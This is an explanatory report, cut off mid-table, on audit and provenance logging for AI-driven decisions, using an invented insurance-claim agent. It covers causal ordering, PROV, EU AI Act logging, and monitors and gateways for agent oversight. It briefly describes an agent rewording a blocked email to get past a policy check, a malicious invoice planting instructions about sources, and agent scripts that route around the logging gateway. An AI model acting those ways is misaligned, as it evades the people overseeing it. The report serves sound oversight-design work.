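# Using complete audit and provenance logs to govern automated decisions

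## What audit logs and provenance records contain

An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone can check them later. A provenance record also shows which earlier data, messages and approvals each event depended on. Organisations can use the two together to govern automated decisions, which are choices that software makes or largely determines and that affect people or systems. Examples include a model scoring a loan application and an AI agent sending a payment. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling tools such as databases, websites and payment systems.

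An event is one recorded occurrence, such as an input, a data read, a model output, an approval or an action. Its log entry usually holds more than a time and a name. The auditing engine in *A^2E* (2026), for instance, uses the OpenTelemetry format, an open standard for tracing what software does. Each entry covers one operation and holds its start and end times, status and context, along with an identifier for the whole run and a link to the operation that led to it.

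In a provenance graph, each event is a node with an arrow to every earlier event it depended on. Following the arrows back from an event along every branch gives its causal history, which is all the earlier events that may have influenced it.

### One insurance claim as a log and as a graph

Here is the log of an invented insurance claim. Events e2 to e5 fall between 09:00 and 10:40.

| Event | Time | Who or what acted | What happened |
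|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 09:00 | Claimant | A claim for €1,800 arrives |
| e2 | | AI agent | Reads the claimant's medical and bank details |
| e3 | | AI agent | Fetches a repair invoice from an outside website |
| e4 | | Fraud model | Returns a score of 0.31 |
| e5 | | AI agent | Proposes paying €1,800 |
| e6 | 10:40 | A person | Approves that amount |
| e7 | 11:05 | AI agent | Makes the payment |
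| e8 | 11:06 | AI agent | Tries to email the repair shop |

The insurer had also made two earlier payments to the same bank account, 12 and 20 days before.

The graph of this run has a different shape from the list. Events e2 and e3 each point back to e1, because the claim names the claimant and contains a link to the invoice. The score in e4 points to e1 and e2, which hold the data the agent sent to the fraud model. The proposal in e5 points to all four events before it, and the approval in e6 points to the proposal. The payment in e7 points to e6 for permission, to e5 for the amount and to e2 for the account number. The email in e8 points to e3, because the shop's address was on the invoice. It also points to every other event, because the language model still had the whole run, including the medical details, in its input when it wrote the email.

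The causal history of the payment is therefore e1 to e6. It includes the invoice, which the payment drew on only indirectly, through the proposal. The two earlier payments are not part of it because nothing in this run read them. To find them, someone has to search the log for the account number.

### Why order in time is not dependence

The fraud model did not use the invoice, though a reader could easily conclude that it did because e3 is above e4 in the table. The agent sent its request to the fraud model and then fetched the invoice while the model was running.

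Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gave the standard account of this difference. He described a system as a set of processes that exchange messages, where each process is a sequence of events. What counts as one event is a choice: the run of a whole subprogram can be one, or a single machine instruction. He then defined "happened before", written a → b, as the smallest relation that meets three conditions:

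1. If a and b occur in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

His arrow runs from earlier to later events, opposite to the arrows of a provenance graph. The notation a → b means that a could have causally affected b. Two different events a and b are concurrent if neither a → b nor b → a holds, meaning that neither could have affected the other. The definition does not use physical time.

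Lamport also showed how to number events so that the numbers are consistent with this relation. Each process keeps a counter and increases it between events. Every message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. Suppose the insurer's agent receives the claim at 1, reads the details at 2, sends its request to the fraud model at 3 and fetches the invoice at 4. The fraud model receives the request at 4 and returns its score at 5. If a → b, then a has the lower number, but a can also have the lower number when a and b are concurrent. For example, fetching the invoice has number 4 and returning the score has number 5, but the two events are concurrent.

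An audit log usually puts all events into one sequence, although the events themselves determine only a partial order. Lamport timestamps can also produce a single sequence, with an arbitrary rule for ties, but different clocks give different sequences, so some of the order comes from the clocks rather than the events. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding parent identifiers, message sequence numbers and references to versions of stored data, which show what information could have informed each decision.

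An event that "happened before" another could have influenced it, but may not have. The same agent made the payment at 11:05 and tried to send the email at 11:06, so e7 → e8, but the payment may have had no effect on the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, therefore records timestamps on the nodes and does not link two steps merely because one followed the other. It also distinguishes use from dependence. Software can log that a step took a document as input, but somebody usually has to infer whether the result would have been different without it, for instance by running the step again with the document removed. The weakest evidence comes from links an agent declares about itself, since a language model may cite a passage it did not use.

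*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agent logs contain few dependence links of any sort. The order of calls is not a reliable substitute, since a call may reuse a file from many steps earlier and neighbouring calls may be unrelated. The paper's prototype reconstructs the links afterwards. It draws a firm link when a later call names an identifier, path or web address that an earlier response produced, and it marks looser matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates. The approach is sensible, but there is little evidence for it so far. The team had annotated ten logs by hand, with 234 correct links, and had not finished its evaluation. OpenTelemetry's parent links do not fill the gap, because they only connect an operation to the one that led to it. In the claims example, the invoice fetch and the payment could both have the same agent run as their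 parent, with no link between them.

### The W3C PROV vocabulary

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a common vocabulary for provenance. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the terms, and the *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains them in plainer language. The central terms apply to the insurance claim as follows.

| PROV term | Meaning | In the claims example |
|---|---|---|
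| Entity | A physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects | The invoice, the score |
| Activity | Something that occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities | Fetching the invoice, scoring the claim |
| Agent | Something that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity | The approver, the AI agent, the insurer |
| Used | An activity began to make use of an entity | The scoring used the claim |
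| Was generated by | An activity finished producing a new entity | The scoring generated 0.31 |
| Was derived from | One entity is at least partly due to another | The proposal derives from the claim |
| Acted on behalf of | An agent worked for another agent, which keeps some responsibility | The AI agent acted for the insurer |

In PROV, the term "agent" covers people and organisations as well as AI agents. PROV also splits a log entry such as event e3 into an activity (fetching the invoice) and an entity (the invoice itself). Later activities can then use the invoice without referring to the fetching again.

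In the primer's example, a blogger named Betty suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The chart's provenance record contains one activity that used a government dataset and a list of regions to generate regional totals, and a second that used the totals to generate the chart. It also lists Derek as the person who did both, on behalf of the company Chart Generators Inc. Betty can use the record to check the data and each step for the mistake, and to ask Derek or the company about it.

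The term "was derived from" needs the most care, because a chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. W3C deliberately did not specify how to establish what else derivation requires. For example, a painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. The painting activity used that paint and generated the picture, but people wouldn't normally say the picture was derived from the paint. Similarly, the agent read the medical details in e2 before it proposed €1,800, but the figure may have come entirely from the claim and the invoice.

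Responsibility and content can also take different routes. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get permission to act, uses one graph for who handed authority to whom and a separate one for where content came from and where it can go. In the claims example, authority passes from the insurer to the agent, but content also enters from an outside website that has no authority over the insurer's money or emails. Determining whether something on that website prompted the email in e8 requires both graphs.

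### Decision provenance: following data across organisations

An automated decision may depend on components that other organisations run, such as a website or a fraud model. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) centres its proposal on this problem. It argues that much work on accountable algorithms has focused more on the model that makes the decision than on the systems around it, where data passes between organisations. Once an organisation sends data to another, it usually can no longer track it. A faulty sensor can cause a run of bad decisions elsewhere, far enough away in time and place that nobody connects them to the sensor.

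Decision provenance means recording the inputs that led to a decision, the decision itself and its downstream effects, along with the legal entity responsible at each stage. Singh and colleagues compare it to tracking goods through a supply chain. The record should help an investigator find where to look before examining a particular model in detail.

They also give legal reasons. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to use personal data only in ways compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. An insurer that gets data from a third party can hardly comply without knowing the terms on which the third party obtained it. The regulation also restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an organisation that relies on data from elsewhere has to know whether one of the permitted grounds applies.

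Singh and colleagues offered a concept and a research agenda, but no working system to test. The hardest problem on their agenda may be incentives. A record that shows who caused a harm can be used against the organisation that keeps it, so each organisation in the chain has a reason to record selectively. But an organisation that acted properly can use the same record to clear itself, which is a reason to keep complete records.

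### Three uses of the record

An organisation can consult the record before an action takes effect. At 11:05, before the payment goes out, a monitor (a program outside the deciding system that reads events and allows, blocks or flags actions) can look for an earlier approval of the same amount. It finds e6 and allows the payment. This is a history-based rule, whose verdict depends on earlier events as well as the action itself. The rule protects the insurer only under complete mediation, which means the system must record and check every relevant action before it can take effect. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026), a software library for controlling agents, runs the check before execution because a later trace can explain a bad call but cannot prevent it. The library also stores refused attempts. If a monitor blocks the email in e8, the log should keep the attempt, since it may be the most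 informative event of the day.

The second use is searching past records for anomalies. The payment in this claim doesn't look odd on its own. Three payments to one account within 20 days might, but an analyst can see them only by looking across claims. They might equally be honest instalments, so the analyst would need to investigate further before drawing a conclusion.

The third is to reconstruct a decision that someone disputes. If the claimant complains that medical details reached the repair shop, an investigator starts at e8 and works backwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the intermediate steps matter, using the example of an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. A log of only those two actions omits that a policy check blocked the first version, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second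 attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or a way to get around the rules.

### Complete for which questions?

A log can be complete only with respect to a stated set of questions, and it is complete if it holds every event and field needed to answer them. The eight events and the links between them show that a person approved €1,800 before the agent paid it. The approval came at 10:40 and the payment at 11:05, and both point back to the €1,800 proposed in e5. The same log is incomplete for the question of whether the approver had seen the fraud score, because the entry for e6 has no field for what was on the approver's screen.

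Nian and colleagues state the point formally. A rule π needs a set of fields F. If at least one of those fields appears in none of the recorded steps that could help decide π, the verdict is "undecidable from the record", rather than "complied" or "violated". They concede that the result is not deep, but it means in practice that a million more entries in the same format would not settle the question about the fraud score.

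Missing entries cause a similar difficulty. If the log shows no second approval, perhaps nobody gave one, or perhaps the system failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run, but they treat the problem as open. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds a distinction that a log can easily record, between evidence that someone withheld under a policy, which an auditor can request, and evidence that the system never captured.

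## Deciding what to record

An organisation can choose the fields of its log by starting with the questions people will ask later and working back to the facts that would answer them. The eight entries for the insurance claim do not show whether the approver had seen the fraud score. To fix that, the insurer can take four steps:

1. Put the question in a form that has a yes or no answer: did the approval screen show the score of 0.31 before the person approved at 10:40?
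2. List the facts that would settle it. These are what the screen showed, when it showed it, when the person approved, and which score was current at that time.
3. Find the event at which each fact exists. The contents of the screen exist only during e6, and the software has to save them then.
4. Imagine one run in which the answer is yes and another in which it is no, and write out the log that each would leave. If the two logs are identical, a field is missing.

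The fourth step catches easily overlooked gaps. The entry for e8, "tries to email the repair shop", would be the same whether or not the email contained medical details. To tell the two cases apart, the insurer needs the email's text, or a marker that software computed from it before sending.

Some facts can disappear for reasons outside the insurer's control. The invoice in e3 is on someone else's website, and the owner can replace it at any time. Logging only the web address would not show which invoice the agent read, so the insurer has to store its own copy. The supplier may also update the fraud model, so the entry for e4 has to include the model's version.

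### Five conditions and how to measure them

An insurer that works only from its own questions may miss an important one. Nian and colleagues provide a more general checklist, based on the parts of an auditor's finding: an action, its context, a verdict under a stated rule, whoever was responsible, and the protection on the supporting record. Each part depends on one condition, which has two measures.

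| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate*: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. *Record fidelity*: the average share of necessary fields in the entries for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: the share of phases of the run that the log shows. *Gap burden*: the number of steps, or the time, in the phases it does not show |
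| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | *Structural policy decidability rate*: the share of rules that the log can settle. *Audit detection latency*: the time from a violation until the log can show it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: the share of relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. *Attribution chain depth*: the average length of chain that an auditor can recover |
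| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | *Integrity strength*: a four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures. *Verification cost*: the time it takes to check the whole record |

The two measures of action recoverability separate missing events from missing fields. Let S be the set of relevant actions and C the actions in S that have some entry in the log. Then:

- action coverage rate = |C| / |S|
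- record fidelity = the average, over the actions in C, of (necessary fields in the log) / (necessary fields)

The claim has six relevant actions (e2, e3, e4, e6, e7 and e8), and the log has an entry for each, so its coverage rate is 1. Suppose the payment entry needs four fields (amount, account, time and the approval the payment relied on) but holds only the amount and the time. Its fidelity is 0.5. If the other five entries are complete, the average fidelity is 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92, which looks good even though the log doesn't show where the money went.

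Lifecycle coverage is the share of phases that appear in the log. A phase is an unbroken run of steps of the same kind, such as gathering evidence or getting approval. Retries and refused attempts also count. Coverage can mislead, because a value of 0.9 could mean that one step is missing or that a thousand are. Gap burden distinguishes these cases.

Policy checkability depends on the rules an organisation has chosen. Suppose the insurer has three:

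- A person must approve the amount before payment.
- The approver must see the fraud score.
- No medical details may leave the company.

The eight entries settle only the first of the three rules, so the decidability rate is 1/3. The insurer could raise the rate to 1 by dropping the other two rules, so the rate means little without the list of rules. The measure also covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Nian and colleagues exclude rules that need judgement about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

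Detection latency is the time from a violation until someone could find it in the log, even if nobody looks then. If the insurer's systems upload their entries at midnight, a violation at 11:06 a.m. has a latency of almost 13 hours.

The payment counts toward attribution completeness only if an auditor can recover every link in its chain, which might run from the payment service to the AI agent and then to the claims handler who assigned the case. The recovered chain ends at the first gap, so a log that records the payment service and the handler but omits the agent has a depth of 1.

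Most of these measures are hard to use in practice because they compare the log with what happened, including events the log missed. The insurer can calculate its coverage rate for a test run it scripted, or compare its payments with the bank's statement, but it can't calculate the rate from the log alone.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when seven of the ten measures reach thresholds that the organisation sets. They leave out detection latency, chain depth and verification cost because these describe how hard an audit would be, not whether one is possible. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds. Thresholds also deal better with accidents than with concealment, because a log that covers 99% of actions will meet most of the thresholds, and the missing 1% may be what someone wanted to hide. The measures help to find weak places, but the insurer still needs its list of questions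 to judge whether the log is good enough.

The team has not yet fully audited a deployed system under all five conditions, and its argument that five are enough is informal. It proposes that developers publish an "Auditability Card" answering the five questions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing or have become detached from the system's output.

### Proposition 1: what one missing field does

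The strongest reason to choose fields early is that a rule stays undecidable if none of the relevant log entries contain a field it requires, no matter how many entries the log holds (Nian et al., Proposition 1).

A verdict of "complied" or "violated" requires that the relevant log entries together contain every field the rule needs. If one of those fields is missing from all the entries, neither verdict can be reached.

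The result applies to every rule that requires the missing field. If the insurer does not record what was on the approver's screen, it cannot check for any claim whether the approver saw the fraud score, the invoice, or a warning about two earlier payments to the same account.

The proposition gives a sufficient condition for failure, so a log can avoid that condition and still not show whether the rule was followed. Suppose a run has two approvals and the log records the screen contents only for the first. The proposition does not apply, because the field is present in one of the relevant entries, but nobody can check the second approval. The comparison of two imagined runs would reveal this gap.

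The fields needed to check a rule can differ from case to case. If a rule says that a person must approve payments above €1,000, checking a payment of €1,800 requires an approval field, but checking a payment of €400 needs only the amount. An organisation that lists the required fields for each case, rather than once for the whole rule, may be able to record less. This report later explains how to check rules when some evidence is missing, but no method can recover a fact that left no trace.

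### Recording the options that were not chosen

A log entry with only "pay €1,800" does not show why the agent proposed that amount rather than a smaller one or a referral to a specialist. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested how much an auditor gains from a record of the alternatives. Brain API is a design for software that takes a goal, finds several ways to meet it, removes those that break a rule, ranks the rest and picks one. The software stores this process in a "decision artifact", which should hold the goal, the rule versions, the context, the candidates, the rejected options with reasons, and the chosen plan with the grounds for choosing it.

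Chernov compared this artifact with the log of an admission controller for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. An admission controller checks one proposed configuration against a set of rules, accepts or rejects it, and logs the verdict with any error message. For test cases, Chernov used ten rules from the Gatekeeper library, a public collection of such rules. Each came with one sample configuration that complied and one that did not, and he gave each pair to his prototype as alternatives. He then asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone.

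| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

The artifact was enough to answer all six questions, and the log was enough to answer two. Chernov, an independent researcher, tested his own system on ten decisions, using questions he had written himself. Three of the four questions that couldn't be answered from the log are about a choice among options, which an admission controller never makes. The comparison therefore shows that a record of alternatives can be used to answer questions about alternatives, but not how often auditors ask those questions or whether the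 answers would improve their work.

To check whether the rule results were right, an auditor needs the text of the rules and the configurations as well as the artifact. Chernov concludes that an auditor can verify a decision without the rules or the original inputs, because in all ten cases the highest-ranked option that the artifact recorded as passing the rules matched the actual choice. This conclusion goes too far. His check takes both the ranking and the pass marks from the artifact, so it would still succeed if the software had applied a rule wrongly and recorded the wrong result.

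Chernov prints one of the ten artifacts in detail, and it is also less complete than its score suggests. It had three of the seven planned contents in full and three in part, but did not record the context. It still scored six out of six because none of the six questions was about context.

For the insurer, the lesson applies to e5. If its software compares full payment, part payment and referral, the log should record all three options and the reasons for rejecting two of them. But a language model may produce a proposal without comparing anything. If the insurer then prompts it to list the alternatives it considered, the list may not describe what happened. The log should mark such a list as generated by the model afterwards and keep it separate from options that the software compared.

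### Recording how people exercised oversight

The entry for e6 would be the same whether the approver studied the invoice for ten minutes or clicked through forty approvals in a row. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs of joint human and AI work commonly have this weakness. These logs record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. But many serious failures come from confusion over who had which role, who delegated what, and whether anyone exercised oversight.

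The paper proposes a minimum set of additional records:

- transfers of authority between people and systems
- the system's declared role and the role it had in practice
- the points at which a person could intervene
- episodes in which someone repaired a misunderstanding
- signs that the person and the system had a shared understanding
- who owned the final decision

Comparing an agent's declared role with its actual role is especially useful. An insurer might describe its agent as an assistant that only suggests amounts. If approvers accept 998 of 1,000 suggestions unchanged, the agent is largely making the decisions. The insurer can calculate that share only if its log keeps both the suggested amount and the final one.

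The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about wrong advice from the airline's chatbot. The examples make the gap plausible, but they do not test whether auditors reach better findings with the extra records.

A log entry showing that a fraud score was on screen for two minutes is evidence only that the approver could have read it. Detailed timing data is also personal data about employees, and it can turn an audit log into a tool for monitoring staff. A reasonable compromise is to record what the screen showed, which choices it offered, what the approver changed and any reason they gave, without tracking every click.

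### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as machinery. An insurer has to check whether its system falls into either group before using these requirements as a guide.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

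- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially since its assessment
- helping the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to monitor it after sale
- helping the deployer, which uses the system, to monitor its operation

Article 12 lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the article states the purposes of logging and leaves the provider to work out the fields. Only the biometric list mentions the people who verify results. The *Interaction-Trace Gap* paper's claim that ordinary logs are not enough for Article 12 is therefore an interpretation, though the duty to support monitoring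 gives it some basis.

The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. *Article 26*, paragraph 6, sets the same minimum for deployers. Since both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, an insurer and the supplier of its fraud model may each hold only part of the evidence.

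None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the EU AI Act. Under the current timetable, the logging duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

Two technical standards should eventually give more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard will connect the technical work to the Act, so that providers who follow it can be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

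Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The StandICT.eu catalogue still lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* standard as a final draft, and the project entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the planned German edition, lists the European version as a final draft too. The catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, about six months before the first logging duties apply, so providers who wait for the final text will have little time to change their systems.

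The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, includes requirements for identifying events to record, continually reassessing that choice, storing logs and protecting privacy. The draft is marked as subject to change without notice. A separate draft, part 3 of the same series, covers human oversight, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry lists 7 October 2026 as the end of the German comment period.

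VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that sells AI consulting, describes an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. Under that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention would each trigger logging. The information to log was mostly about errors: codes, severity, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. The draft left the format open but offered a sample data structure. Error fields would help with a failed payment, but the payment in the claims example succeeded. Explaining why the agent proposed €1,800 would require fields that an error report would not contain.

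### Privacy, retention and cost

Each additional field may help answer another question, but it may also expose more personal data to more people. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits organisations to the personal data they need for their purpose. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with this principle. They suggest selective recording, redaction, controlled access and cryptographic methods, but do not establish which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

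Working back from questions helps here too, because a field that isn't needed to answer any question on the list has no clear reason to be in the log. An investigator needs to know which medical fields the agent read in e2 and where they went afterwards. The field names and the version of the customer record are enough for that, so the diagnosis itself can stay in the customer database.

The largest privacy risk may come from storing the language model's full input at every step. The agent's input still contained the medical details when it wrote the email, so a log of full inputs would copy those details repeatedly. But an investigator who wants to rerun a step without a certain document needs to know exactly what the model received. The insurer could store each document once, under tight access controls, and have the log entries refer to the stored version, though the references would be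 useful only as long as the documents exist.

Account numbers need a different approach, because an analyst has to find repeated payments to the same account. The software can replace each number with a code calculated with a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so the analyst can still find the two earlier payments without seeing the account number. An ordinary hash (a fixed-length code calculated without a key) would be weaker, because anyone with the log could hash every plausible account number and look for a match.

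Deleting a field has the same effect on later audits as never recording it. If the insurer erases the approval screens after six months and a claimant complains in the eighth month, auditors will again be unable to decide the question about the fraud score. The insurer should therefore base retention periods on how long each question can still arise, within the limits of data-protection law, rather than on the legal minimum. Checking a rule about three payments within 20 days requires only a few weeks of history, but a dispute over a refused claim may begin much later.

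The insurer can keep some fields longer than others. It might retain the links between events for years but delete the text of emails much sooner. It can also check records against its rules before deleting them and keep only the verdicts, but a later auditor would then have to trust the earlier check. In either case, the log should record what the insurer deleted, when, and under which policy, so that nobody mistakes a deleted field for one the system never captured.

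Recording an agent's calls seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a tool that checks each call before it runs and writes a signed record. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A language model typically needs 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even the shortest typical response time. The figures come from the team that built Aegis, and nobody else has confirmed them yet. They also exclude storage, access control and the work of reading the records, which are likely to be a greater burden than the delay.

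### A field list for the claims example

The list below covers the questions raised so far about the claim. The insurer would store the invoice, the approval screen and the email text separately, with stricter access and shorter retention, and keep references to them in the log.

| Event | Fields to record | Question they help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All events | Event and run identifiers, time, who or what acted and on whose behalf, software version, earlier events it used, outcome (including refusals, retries and errors) | What happened, in what context, and who was responsible? |
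| e1: claim | Amount, reference to the stored claim and its version | What did the claimant ask for? |
| e2: data read | Names of the fields read, version of the customer record, purpose of the read | Which personal data could have influenced later steps? |
| e3: invoice | Web address, reference to the insurer's own copy | Which invoice did the agent read? |
| e4: fraud score | References to the data sent, supplier, model version, score, threshold for referral at that time | What was the score based on, and should it have led to a referral? |
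| e5: proposal | Amount, options the software compared, reason for rejecting each, versions of the rules | Why €1,800? |
| e6: approval | Approver, limit of their authority, proposal version, reference to the screen contents, available choices, changes made, any reason given | Did the approver see the fraud score, and could they have refused? |
| e7: payment | Amount, keyed code for the account, approval relied on, monitor's verdict, bank's confirmation | Did the approved amount go to the claimant's account, and had the account received earlier payments? |
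| e8: email | Recipient, source of the address, reference to the text and attachments, categories of personal data in them, monitor's verdict, whether the email left the system | Did medical details reach the repair shop? |

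## Capturing every relevant event

The fields listed above are useful only if the insurer's systems write an entry every time one of these events happens. If an old script can also send payments and nobody has connected it to the log, its payments leave no entry.

### Complete mediation

Complete mediation is an old principle of computer security under which the system records and checks every relevant action before it takes effect. Surapani and colleagues apply it to an agent's tool calls. They say the system should check each call as it happens, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start and trusting whatever it does next.

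To get complete mediation for payments, the insurer could:

1. List every route by which money can leave, including the agent's payment tool, scheduled scripts and the bank's own website.
2. Send all of these routes through one service that records and checks each payment.
3. Remove the bank credentials from everything except that service.
4. Try the old routes and confirm that they fail.

Without the third step, mediation depends on every programmer remembering to use the right service. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so the agent never needs to hold one. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) instead describes a system of signed permits, in which the software that carries out an action accepts it only with a permit for that exact action. In a test that the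 product's maker ran on one workstation, none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded.

Complete mediation covers actions, but rules also refer to events that have no outside effect. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also require faithful observation, meaning that the facts supplied to the monitor correctly describe the relevant events, dependencies and identities. The insurer could send every email through one service and still have no entry for e2, when the agent read the medical details. The monitor would then have no basis for stopping the email in e8.

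### Where to put the recording points

Software can record events in three main places.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the application, where it calls the language model and the tools | The model's full input and output, the claim number, the options the software compared | Actions by any other code, such as a script that the agent writes and runs |
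| At a tool gateway, a service between the agent and its tools | Each request and response, including the amount, the account and the caller | The rest of the model's input, and any call that goes around the gateway |
| In the operating system | Program starts, file access and network connections on that machine | The contents of files and messages, and anything on another company's machines |

FORGE records events from inside the application, so its guarantees hold only if the developers have added recording code everywhere a relevant event or action can occur. A new software library with its own way of sending email would create a gap in the record. Running the recorder inside the application also means that one fault can stop both.

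A gateway is a good place to enforce complete mediation because the agent's plan becomes an action there. For e8, the gateway can record the email's recipient and text, but it can't record that the address came from the invoice unless the application passes that information along.

Logging in the operating system is the hardest for an agent to avoid, since even a script it wrote has to go through the operating system to open a network connection. Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, note that operating system logs can reliably trace dependencies between programs but do not include the data that passes between them. For e7, the log would show that a process sent something to the payment service at 11:05, but not that it was an instruction to pay €1,800.

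The insurer therefore needs more than one recording point. It can use the application's records for context and the gateway's for actions, and check both against the operating system's log. If that log shows a connection to the bank from any program other than the gateway, the insurer has found a route it had missed.

### Three ways to obtain provenance links

For each event, the software must also record which earlier events it depended on. This is easy for the payment in e7 if ordinary code copies the account number from the customer record. It is much harder for the email in e8 because a language model wrote it with the whole run in its input.

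The simplest approach is to assume that an output depends on everything the model had read. FORGE does this by linking each message from the model to every message in the history it received. Some of these links are false. For instance, the email is linked to the fraud score even if the score did not affect a single word. Palumbo and colleagues accept this because an extra link may only cause the monitor to block a harmless email, while a missing link could hide a leak. This approach still requires a full record of what the model read. If the agent saves notes to a file and reads them in a later run, the graph has to include that file.

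The agent can also report its own sources. *Agent-Sentry*, which detects unusual agent actions, adds reporting instructions to the agent's prompt and extra fields to each tool's input. The agent has to name the sources of every value in a call and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. This produces far fewer links, but they are unreliable because the model may be wrong, and a malicious invoice could contain instructions to name a different source.

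For this reason, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, do not fully trust the agent's reports. Their software searches for each value in the text the agent retrieved from untrusted sources. If the agent attributes an account number to the user but the same number appears in an outside email, the report is suspect. The search works only for copied values. It would miss a paraphrased diagnosis, and if both the claim and the invoice contain "€1,800", a match can't show which one the agent used.

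The third approach is to track data through the program. The software attaches a label to each value and copies the label to everything it computes from that value, so the account number from e2 would still have the label "customer record" when it reached the payment service. This gives accurate links in ordinary code, but with high overhead. It also doesn't solve the problem of the language model, because nobody can follow a single value through the model's calculations. The model's output has to carry every label from its input, which brings back the false links.

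Some systems reduce this problem by planning ahead. CaMeL, which uses two language models, works out the expected flow of data from the user's request and then enforces it. Sequeira and colleagues report that its developers acknowledge substantial overhead, and that it completed none of the open-ended tasks in one benchmark. Sequeira and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own tool, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

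The insurer can combine the three approaches. Tracking suits account numbers and amounts, which ordinary code can pass along without the model rewriting them. For free text, the insurer should assume that the output depends on the whole input. It can store the agent's own reports as a separate, weaker kind of link to give an investigator a place to start.

### Dependence explosion

The assumption that an output depends on all earlier events works well enough for eight events, but in a long-running process it puts nearly every earlier event into the causal history of each new one. Researchers call this dependence explosion (or dependency explosion).

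Suppose the agent handles 200 claims in one conversation, with eight events per claim. That makes 1,600 events. If each event depends on all the events before it, the graph has 1,600 × 1,599 / 2 = 1,279,200 links, and the causal history of the last payment includes the medical details of 199 other customers. If the agent starts a new conversation for each claim, the graph has at most 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 links per claim, or 5,600 in total.

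Nobody can read a graph with over a million links. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers who work with security-monitoring products wanted a graph to have about 10 to 100 links.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu showed how quickly the problem appears on an ordinary computer. In their example, a user kept a browser and an email program open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. One email contained a link to a malicious program, which the user downloaded and ran. The team then tried several ways of tracing the program back to that email, including their own system, BEEP.

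| Method | Communication channels in the graph | Links in the graph | Could an investigator reach the harmful email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Linux audit log | 251 | 354 | Yes, but with no way to tell it from the other emails |
| Splitting each process at every network read | 39 | 145 | No |
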